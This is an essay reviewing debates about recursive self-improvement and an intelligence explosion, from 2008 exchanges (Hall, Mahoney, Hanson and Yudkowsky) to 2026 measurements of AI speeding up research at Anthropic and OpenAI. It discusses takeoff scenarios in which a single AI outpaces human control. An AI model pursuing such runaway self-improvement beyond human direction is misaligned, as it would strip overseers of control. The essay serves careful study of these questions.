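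In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), Brooks argued that an AGI would need at least to recognize objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, handle things as deftly as a six-year-old, and understand other people as well as an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. In the same issue, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggested testing a machine by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and wrote that no program came close to doing this.

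Another argument, from the computer scientist Eric Baum, was based on evolution. As *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) summarizes it, evolution has compressed a huge amount of information into the structure of our brains and genes. AI researchers would have to replicate that process somehow, and even a crude estimate of the computation involved is discouraging. The post expresses doubt that, within its writer's lifetime, a machine will pass a strong version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

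Yudkowsky responded to the argument that AI was far off by saying that if it took another fifty years, people would have fifty years to plan for it. He also denied that making AI friendly would be the easy part, and wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that it would take an extraordinary effort.

Halevy claimed both that intelligent machines were very far away and that making them friendly would be easy by comparison. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a problem doesn't become easier when a harder one has to be solved first. He may have assumed that anyone who could build an intelligent machine would understand it well enough to choose its goals. That assumption was reasonable if programmers were going to write the machine's intelligence by hand. But developers turned to training instead, and built capable systems before they had a reliable way to set those systems' goals.

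The argument about distance has mostly failed too. Current models describe pictures and use language far better than a small child, though robots' hands have improved more slowly. Baum's estimate turned out not to be a barrier, because developers could train models on existing human writing instead of repeating human evolution. Horvitz's kite analogy needs a similar qualification, because although a kite does not evolve into a 747 on its own, engineers got from the Wright brothers' 1899 kite to the first 747 in seventy years.

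### Limits on growth

Jeff Hawkins, who had founded Palm Computing and a company that built software modelled on the human brain, argued most directly against an intelligence explosion. He told IEEE Spectrum that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that this "might happen quickly", but he thought runaway growth in intelligence would never happen.

Hawkins gave two reasons to expect no intelligence explosion. First, intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a machine can't become an expert just by rewriting its software. Second, exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time exponentially, so it always reaches a limit. He argued that a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but would not lead to infinitely fast ones.

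The reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page on LessWrong that collects objections and answers them, was that physical limits exist but are high enough to let an AI transform the solar system. A simple model of growth shows why the height of the limit matters more than its existence. Suppose that intelligence I grows at a rate r but slows as it approaches a maximum K:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K)

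Suppose intelligence, I, starts at 1, the human level, and its limit, K, is 1,000. If intelligence doubled every year without the limit, it would reach 500 in about nine years, compared with about ten with the limit. People would hardly notice the limit until the machines were hundreds of times more intelligent than they were, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. But if K were 2, there would be no explosion. Hawkins gave no reason to think that the limit was close to the human level. He was arguing against infinite growth, which Yudkowsky had already told Hanson in 1998 that he wasn't predicting.

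Hawkins's argument about training was stronger. The LessWrong page countered that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies at once and share the results among them. This was partly right. Developers can copy a trained model as often as their hardware allows, and a model takes in more text in months than a person could read in many lifetimes. But however clever their models are, AI companies still have to train each new generation, which takes a great deal of computing power, energy and time. The need for training has not stopped AI from improving quickly, but it could still prevent the takeoff in hours or days that Yudkowsky had described. People still disagree about this. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 blog post, argues against the view that AI progress has strict "speed limits".

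Brooks expected economic and social forces to produce more intelligent machines generation by generation, making the singularity "a period, not an event". He also thought people had nothing to fear, because they would build the same technologies into their own heads and bodies and stay a step ahead of the machines. The LessWrong page's answer to similar hopes was that engineers can't take a powerful algorithm from an AI and install it in their own brains. So far machines have improved over many generations, as Brooks expected, but people have not upgraded their brains to keep up, so his reason for not worrying looks much weaker than his forecast of gradual progress.

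### More pressing problems

Many skeptics thought that an intelligence explosion, even if possible, deserved less attention than existing problems. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science journalist John Horgan argued that the brain was far too complex to replicate soon. He called the singularity a religious vision and wanted engineers to work on problems such as poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, took a milder view in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepting that superintelligent AIs might exist in a century. But he thought this was less likely than people supposed and no excuse for neglecting war and disease.

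A blogger replied in *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008) that it was insulting to suggest that research on thinking machines distracts people from the "real" problems. A better reply is that the distraction argument is about priorities and does not bear on how likely an intelligence explosion is. The software entrepreneur Eric Hahn, one of the three people in the magazine who expected a singularity within 70 years, still thought that improving the health and education of existing people would do more good over the next few decades.

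The nearer-term problems that the AAAI panel listed remain relevant. Its members worried that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to learn about people in depth and secretly act against them, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case in 2009. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake. They also wondered what would happen when machines appeared to care about people without having feelings, and millions of people now talk to chatbots that give that impression.

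Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, answered the panel with a different argument from the Singularity Institute's. He granted that people might keep control of intelligent machines, but pointed out that the machines would not necessarily serve everyone. Their owners could use them to put people out of work, invade their privacy or keep dictators in power with robot armies. He also feared that if the rich could buy larger artificial minds and use them to become richer, nobody else could ever catch up. He wanted regulation, treaties and a public debate well before such machines existed.

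In 2009 very few people were working on self-improving AI, so a modest research effort would have taken little away from other problems. Some of the work would also have been useful even without an intelligence explosion. The panel itself had recommended better methods for verifying what a complex system will do, and these could help prevent a fatal error in hospital software as well as the loss of control that most of its members doubted would occur.

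## Could a program keep improving itself?

Hawkins argued that growth in intelligence must stop somewhere, but the self-improving programs that researchers had built all stopped at a low level. Hall, the computer scientist who doubted a sudden takeoff, asked whether a general limit explained these failures or whether nobody had yet found the right design.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) began with Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that sixty programmers could write an intelligent program in fifty years if none of their work was wasted. Turing thought it would be quicker to program a child's mind and then teach it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics. Half a century later, nobody had built a program that could learn and grow as Turing had hoped.

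### The bootstrap fallacy

By then many researchers believed that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy". They had watched one learning program after another improve for a while and then get stuck. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their makers had defined. More general programs improved only when somebody added to their code.

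The most common examples were Eurisko and Lenat's earlier program AM, which looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. Hall found this ironic because these two programs had come closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. Both worked by searching, and each new concept they found made the search harder because it could be combined with the old ones. A program that combines concepts in pairs has 4,950 pairs to try when it knows 100 concepts, and 499,500 when it knows 1,000. Each discovery therefore takes longer than the last unless the good combinations multiply as fast as the bad ones.

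Another argument was that no known mind improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee. People learn fast as children and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and nobody's intelligence grows faster and faster.

Another argument was theoretical and relied on "inductive bias", the assumptions a learner uses to choose among the many patterns that fit what it has seen. For example, the number after 2, 4 and 8 is 16 if the numbers double, but 14 if the gaps between them grow by two. A learner that always expects doubling will learn quickly where things double and fail elsewhere, while a learner with no expectations can't predict anything. According to this argument, any program that learns fast enough to be useful can learn only certain things.

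### Science as an example of open-ended improvement

Hall suspected that all these examples fell below a threshold. A simple calculating machine can do only a few tasks, but a computer with a small set of basic abilities can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He asked whether learning has a similar threshold, above which a program can keep improving forever.

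He treated this question separately from speed. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same money would buy one that ran a thousand times faster and could read a book in a second. But it might still be unable to understand anything that a person could not.

Evolution gave Hall one reason to think that such a threshold exists. Like AM, evolution searches a space that grows with each success, so it should have stalled at single-celled life, as AM stalled in mathematics. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows. Another reason was the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which can find any regularity in any data. No computer can run it exactly, but programs can approximate it more and more closely, and Hall saw no fixed level at which they would have to stop.

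Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old, and may cling to a mistaken theory. The community outlives its members, and it included Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when most geologists rejected it. This answers the argument from inductive bias, because many people with different assumptions can together find the ones that fit. Hall reasoned that if engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a scientist, they can build a community of such machines, and that community could improve without limit.

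But science keeps improving partly because scientists take in new information from experiments, and because their number and budgets have grown enormously over the centuries. Hall's example shows that a community can keep learning when it has a supply of observations and a growing workforce, but not that a fixed group of minds would keep up the same pace. Later economists set out to measure whether it would.

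Hall concluded that any takeoff would be slower than people imagined, because AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. He was wrong about programming, which became one of the first skilled jobs in which AI did much of the work.

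### Superhuman ability at the start

Hall argued in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay drawn from his paper for AGI-08, that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular. He said they seem to assume that the AI already has superhuman abilities when it starts to improve itself. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on improving AI, so adding an AI as capable as one of them would make almost no difference to the pace.

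To find an upper limit, Hall imagined that all 30,000 researchers created AIs able to replace them, resigned, and gave up their salaries to pay for the computers. The AI workforce would grow as computers became cheaper, and its own research would make each AI more efficient. Hall estimated that after ten years it would be equivalent to about 5 billion people, having slightly more than tripled every year. He thought the real rate would be lower, because the slowest part of the process would hold back the rest. Growth at the upper limit would be far slower than a takeoff in hours, but people living through it would still find it fast.

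A defender of the overnight takeoff could answer that an AI might start out no better than a person at most tasks but far better at programming. Hall replied that programmers quickly turn any advance in automatic programming into tools for themselves. If programming were easy to automate, they would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive, and in 2009 they did not.

The observation on which Hall based his reply no longer holds. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the AI company Anthropic found that its developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Hall was right that human programmers would get the tools first, and as a result progress came gradually over years instead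 of in a single night.

### Mahoney's request for a model

Matt Mahoney, the programmer who worked on data compression, wanted something more precise than analogies. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to the SL4 mailing list on 15 June 2008, he asked whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement, even a very simple one in which simulated agents made themselves more intelligent (Mahoney, 2008). The agents had to work out for themselves how to improve, so he ruled out agents that were told how and programs that changed at random while an outside rule picked the winners.

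Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he predicted that computers would match the brain's computing power within a few decades, and that people could then raise a machine's intelligence by upgrading its hardware. He also estimated that the human genome contains only about 10 million bits, while an adult brain learns about a billion. If so, the instructions for building a mind are short enough for people to understand.

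One of his arguments against it was that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent. People don't know how to test for an IQ above 200, and he knew of no example of self-improvement, in any animal or machine, that didn't rely on something like evolution. His most technical argument was that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity, meaning one whose shortest description is longer than its own.

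The argument about testing seems to rest on a confusion between recognizing a good answer and finding one. Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and in a message of 20 June Mahoney considered using them. An agent could make a randomly altered copy of itself and play it at chess, and the loser would be deleted. After many rounds the survivor should play very well. However, the copy might reject the rules, and the agents might eventually play perfectly and be unable to improve further.

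Factoring larger and larger numbers would provide a test that never ran out. But Mahoney objected that nobody has proved factoring to be hard, and that people believe it is hard only because so many have tried and failed. An agent that succeeded would show only that it was slightly more intelligent than everyone who had failed.

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, came close to Mahoney's chess experiment. It started with the rules and random moves, played against itself, and within a day was stronger than the best existing chess program. No stronger player had to judge its games, because the rules determine who wins. But AlphaZero's developers wrote its learning method, which stayed the same throughout, so the program got better at chess but not at improving itself.

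Passing a test that everyone else has failed is also more impressive than Mahoney allowed. Rodriguez mentions in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The problem was the Jacobian conjecture, and the counterexample that settled it was very hard to find but quick to verify. Mahoney's difficulty remains for tasks with no easy way to check the answer, such as judging which line of research will matter in five years.

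### Complexity and usefulness

Mahoney's argument from complexity seems to prove that self-improvement is impossible. If program A writes program B, then A plus the instruction "run this" is a complete description of B. That description is hardly longer than A's, so B can't be much more complex than A. If intelligence requires complexity, a program can't write one that is much more intelligent than itself.

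Another member of the list, Peter de Blanc, showed on 22 June that the claim is false as Mahoney had stated it. He imagined a machine that carries a model number and builds exact copies of itself, except that each copy's number is one higher. Machine 1 builds machine 2, machine 2 builds machine 3, and so on for ever. These machines are all different, but only a finite number of machines can have descriptions as short as machine 1's, so some later machine must have a longer one. The first such machine is more complex than the machine that built it.

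The complexity therefore grows without any limit, but it grows extremely slowly. To describe machine number n, it is enough to describe machine 1 and give the number n. Writing K for complexity, this means that

K(machine n) ≤ K(machine 1) + about log₂ n

in bits. After a million copies, the increase is at most about 20 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. So de Blanc had refuted the exact statement without weakening the idea behind it, which is that a program working in isolation can't produce much new information.

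Thomas McCabe gave the better reply two days later. McCabe accepted de Blanc's example but said that it missed the point, since a theorem already limits the complexity of what a program can output:

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + a small constant

He argued that this limit hardly matters, because complexity doesn't measure usefulness. A billion personal computers take little more information to describe than one, but they can do vastly more work. Similarly, a short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to choose a move. A program that plays almost as well but chooses each move in a second is much more useful, and an AI could make many improvements of this kind without adding any information.

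McCabe's theorem also has a term for the input, and any machine in the real world receives a huge amount of input. By Mahoney's own figures, a person learns about a hundred times as much information as the genome contains. The complexity argument therefore applies to a program shut off from the world, and people who build an AI have good reason to give it data.

### Self-improvement or a program with a goal

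On 14 September Mahoney returned with a self-improving program, which he called rather trivial, and a draft paper that tried to define recursive self-improvement rigorously. A member who signed as Denis objected that "rewriting itself" is not a clear idea, because there is no real distinction in a computer between a program and the data it works on. A program that changes its own code can't do anything that a fixed program couldn't do by changing its data.

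Mahoney agreed two days later, in a message that Denis quoted in October. He conceded that the definitions in his paper did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal that does better when it has more time to run. A chess program that searches one move deeper with every extra minute would meet the definition, but nobody would call it a seed AI.

He would count books on how to write books and the use of computers to design faster ones as self-improvement, but not education, evolution or economic development, because a teacher has different goals from the student, and an economy has different goals from the people in it. He suggested that real self-improvement uses no outside information beyond what was available at the start, and that those who carry it out must know the goal and be able to test their progress.

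By this standard, Hall's scientific community does not improve itself, since it depends on experiments. Neither does any AI company, because its staff collect new data and test their models on real tasks. Mahoney's own example of faster computers also fails it, since engineers have to build and test the chips. His definition described something programs can't do very well, but it excluded nearly every process that might lead to more intelligent machines.

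### AI that speeds up AI research

People still disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed that some people use the term for any case in which AI helps to improve AI. AI already does this, but others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

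The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, which is that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that METR thought new staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them could have sustained it for so long.

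Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though METR was very unsure of this figure. It warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and it thought progress might have been unusually slow in the comparison period. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up twelvefold when each person in it does.

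The acceleration surprised some close observers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that the change is much harder to see from Anthropic's released models alone.

At OpenAI, AI agents have taken over a growing share of research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often they finished a task without help:

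| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks when monitoring a training run, but in only 25 percent when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The company's researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the figures don't measure the agents' ability alone.

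OpenAI's overall progress has accelerated much less than these success rates might suggest. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of a capabilities index. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, put the earlier rate at 14 points. The pace rose by about 17 percent while the agents' success rate on the shorter tasks doubled. The article also reports that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some researchers had developed theirs in conversation with an agent.

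### Growth that sustains itself

None of this shows that the process could sustain itself. Good drills help people mine the iron for more drills, but the number of drills doesn't grow ever faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration".

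In their model, AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which reach the same results with less computing power. More efficient algorithms make the next AI more capable, and it then helps more with the research. Progress sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. The effect of efficiency on capability is c, which they put at 6.5 on Epoch AI's index, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Finally, e is how much each extra point adds to research effort.

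With these values, the condition holds if each point adds at least about 15 percent. Put another way, algorithms that are twice as efficient have to produce an AI that at least doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of what had happened so far. The most capable Claude model in their comparison scored 16 points more than the one that Anthropic released in February 2025, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Since

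1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4

each point had added about 9 percent. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises research effort by only about half. The estimate is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how much AI helps them, but the number also appears to be rising.

This is the first serious attempt to measure something like the k in Fermi's pile. At 9 percent a point, r × e × c is a little under 0.6, below the critical value of 1. As in the pile, even a value of ½ doubles the total effect of each improvement, so AI can double the pace of research while progress still depends on people adding researchers and chips. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is therefore consistent either with a process that can't sustain itself or with one that is about to. METR's researchers wrote in their note that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

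The acceleration could also be real but limited to certain kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly elsewhere. Mahoney ran into this problem in 2008, when he looked for a test that agents could use to judge their offspring and could think only of puzzles like chess and factoring.

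### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rapid growth could last even if it began. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the further assumption that the growth of their intelligence will keep accelerating until it has increased by several orders of magnitude. World population, for comparison, grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth slowed.

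Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. He argues that these declines come from the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with AIs would not prevent them.

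The history of chips also supports the other side, because chips kept improving at much the same rate for those forty years. The industry offset the growing difficulty of the problems by putting far more people and money into them. AI could do the same if it added research effort faster than the problems became harder. Cunningham and colleagues' condition already accounts for the growing difficulty, since r falls when ideas become harder to find. Thorstad has given a good reason to expect r to fall as AI advances, but he hasn't shown that the whole product must stay below 1.

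He also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be the experiments, which need a lot of computing power, or the judgement of the people who choose them. Some improvements also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as efficient.

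A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and engineers usually turn to the slow part once they have dealt with the rest. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion. One or two years of faster progress would be weak evidence for or against Thorstad's main claim. He accepts that research can advance quickly for a while and doubts only that it can do so through many rounds of improvement.

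### What would settle the question

The hardest number to measure is e, the amount that a more capable AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for it. Most of the figures are people's own guesses, and experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial with software developers probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it could not tell from the results how large the benefit was.

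AI companies could run a better experiment by randomly assigning successive models to similar research teams, giving every team the same computing power, and comparing how much progress each one made. A gain of well over 15 percent for each point on the index would suggest that the feedback had become strong enough to sustain itself. To interpret the result, outsiders would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving and how the company divided its research budget among staff, experiments and running its own AI models.

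One such result would still not answer Thorstad, who doubts that the gains will last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test that follows a series of AI systems, each of which helps produce the next. Each successor must be able to make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. A faster pace of progress does not count by itself, because a company can achieve that by adding researchers and chips.

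Anthropic already has some of the data that outsiders would need, and METR saw part of it, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

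## Would one AI project suddenly overtake the rest of the world?

If an AI improved itself enough to keep the process going, the project that built it might get far ahead of everyone else, or its improvements might spread to rivals, customers and suppliers until the whole economy grew faster. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which was more likely on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008.

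*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. "Foom" was their word for the event Yudkowsky feared, in which a single AI, a "brain in a box in a basement", becomes far more capable than anything else on earth within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

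According to Hanson, they agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It stays secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He thought anyone who found UberTool absurd should explain why a small team with a self-improving AI was more believable.

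The closest real example of UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. Engelbart understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone and had a skilled team working on tools to improve tools. But these tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

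Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users. Rivals also copy what they see, and firms buy from one another, so a leader shares some of its gains with its suppliers. He listed the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He thought this was one of the main reasons human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not.

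A word processor helps people type up their ideas, Yudkowsky argued, but not to have them. A tool that seems to make its user 20 percent more productive may add only 2 percent to the kind of thinking that leads to better tools. Engelbart's team also got most of its technology from other people. If a group makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, then a 50 percent rise in its own productivity speeds up its progress by

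0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005

or half a percent. Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work that outsiders had been doing.

### Hanson's forecast from past growth

Hanson expected rapid change. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided human history into three eras of roughly steady growth. He measured growth in the first, the foraging era, by population because foragers left no economic records.

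| Economy | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

If the next speed-up is between 60 and 250 times, the new doubling time will be between

15 years ÷ 60 = 3 months

and

15 years ÷ 250 ≈ 22 days.

Hanson gave a doubling time for world output of "a week to a month", which is shorter than his own figures imply. Even a doubling time of three months would multiply output sixteenfold in a year. Judging by the number of doublings in each era, he thought the change to faster growth might already be overdue. A comparison with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, suggested a date around 2075.

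Hanson argued that an improvement to one small sector could not cause such a jump. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of the US economy. About two thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human workers would matter far more. He thought the best chance of getting one within a century was to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. Building the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Growth would then accelerate even if no machine was more intelligent than a person, because companies could make skilled workers as fast as they could make computers.

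Hanson expected this growth to be worldwide because the advantage of going first had shrunk in the more recent transitions. The first living things left no trace of any rivals, and humans displaced their nearest relatives, but the first farmers and the first industrial nations gained much less over everyone else. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily by then. He expected the next transition to follow the recent pattern unless new barriers to sharing information were as high as those between humans and chimpanzees.

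The forecast relies on two speed-ups, which are very little evidence about a third. Hanson acknowledged this when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series did not continue. He put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

### Why Yudkowsky expected a stall or a runaway

Yudkowsky distrusted the forecast because people with much the same brains had produced all of this growth. His example was Moore's law, which he described as computing power doubling every 18 months. He wouldn't bet against someone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015. But the trend depended on engineers who all thought at the same speed. If engineers could think a million times faster, he argued, progress should be faster too, even if nobody could calculate by how much.

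He described several ways in which steady effort can produce a sudden jump. In a cascade, one development leads to the next. Farming led to writing because people needed to record debts, and its surpluses fed people in cities who could specialize. In a cycle, the same step repeats and feeds itself, like the fissions in Fermi's nuclear reactor. An insight makes a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did for physics.

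Of these, he thought only recursion had no real precedent. Evolution built the human brain and humans invented science, but scientists have not redesigned the brain. An AI that invents a better way to store memories can immediately use it while working on the next invention.

Yudkowsky explained the effect of recursion with a bond that pays $10 a year. If its owner spends the interest, her total return grows in a straight line. If she buys more bonds with it, it grows exponentially. Growth that depended only on time now depends on how much has already accumulated, so

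y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y).

He then imagined that the engineers who design computer chips were themselves programs running on those chips. Let y be the amount of time the engineers have experienced, and suppose that chip speed grows as eʸ, in suitable units. Faster chips give the engineers more time to think in each calendar year, so

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

This becomes infinite at time C. It is a continuous version of the series he had given Hanson in 1998, and he again said that nothing like it would really happen. He contrasted it with an ordinary chip company, Intel. He guessed that if someone gave Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen, whereas engineers who themselves ran on the chips would speed up enormously.

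The feedback can also fade. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can work on its own code. If a compiler makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to find more improvements, it might then be 24 percent faster than the original, then 24.8 percent, and never get beyond 25 percent. Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". A smooth rise that people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

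The mathematics doesn't support so narrow a keyhole. Take the simple case

dy/dt = yᵃ

starting from y = 1. If a is 2, y becomes infinite at t = 1. If a is ½, y reaches 4 at t = 2, 9 at t = 4 and 100 at t = 18. It keeps growing and never explodes, and the same is true of any a above zero and up to one. Yudkowsky's more defensible claim, which he made in a comment, was that the growth would probably be far too slow or far too fast by human standards because nothing tied it to the human timescale. But while people still direct the research, raise the money and build the data centres, their pace does limit the AI's.

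Hanson compared the argument to the pitch of a start-up that tries many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them demand grows either very slowly or very fast. The founders then ask for a million dollars because even a 0.1 percent chance of the fast case would be worth it. They have shown only that they can write down a model of explosive growth. Economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth helps another. Cheaper transport, for example, allows more specialization, including in how transport is made. Hanson said these loops usually add up to ordinary exponential growth.

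Yudkowsky argued against strong diminishing returns by pointing out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Evolution had produced a species that does science without making its brain a thousand times as large. Hanson replied that this was far from enough to show that returns had not diminished. People also tend to make the easiest improvements first, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns in almost any field.

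This dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that many researchers had tested on familiar cases, such as economists' theories of growth. Yudkowsky asked which tested idea would have let an observer predict the effects of human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's own model of an economy with intelligent machines had ever cheaper workers but none who thought faster than people. Hanson answered that a simple model should combine the number of workers and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, arguing that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

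In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to that of a very clever person, then slightly beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings. He allowed that they might reach average human ability this way, but thought it unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. AI's actual development has been much closer to this gradual path. Developers raised AI's abilities step by step over several years, and AI has now settled mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Progress has neither stalled nor exploded. But AI now does part of the research, and at least one company's progress has sped up, so an explosion could still come later than he expected.

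### Concessions and the 2011 debate

During the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that economists treat new discoveries as something that engineers produce in a black box. He retracted the claim after Hanson and another reader pointed him to a literature on how discoveries are produced. After reading some of it, he still objected to a model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, because it left out how anyone thinks of a good combination. He also accepted that farming had been a major turning point and that most self-improving AIs would stall.

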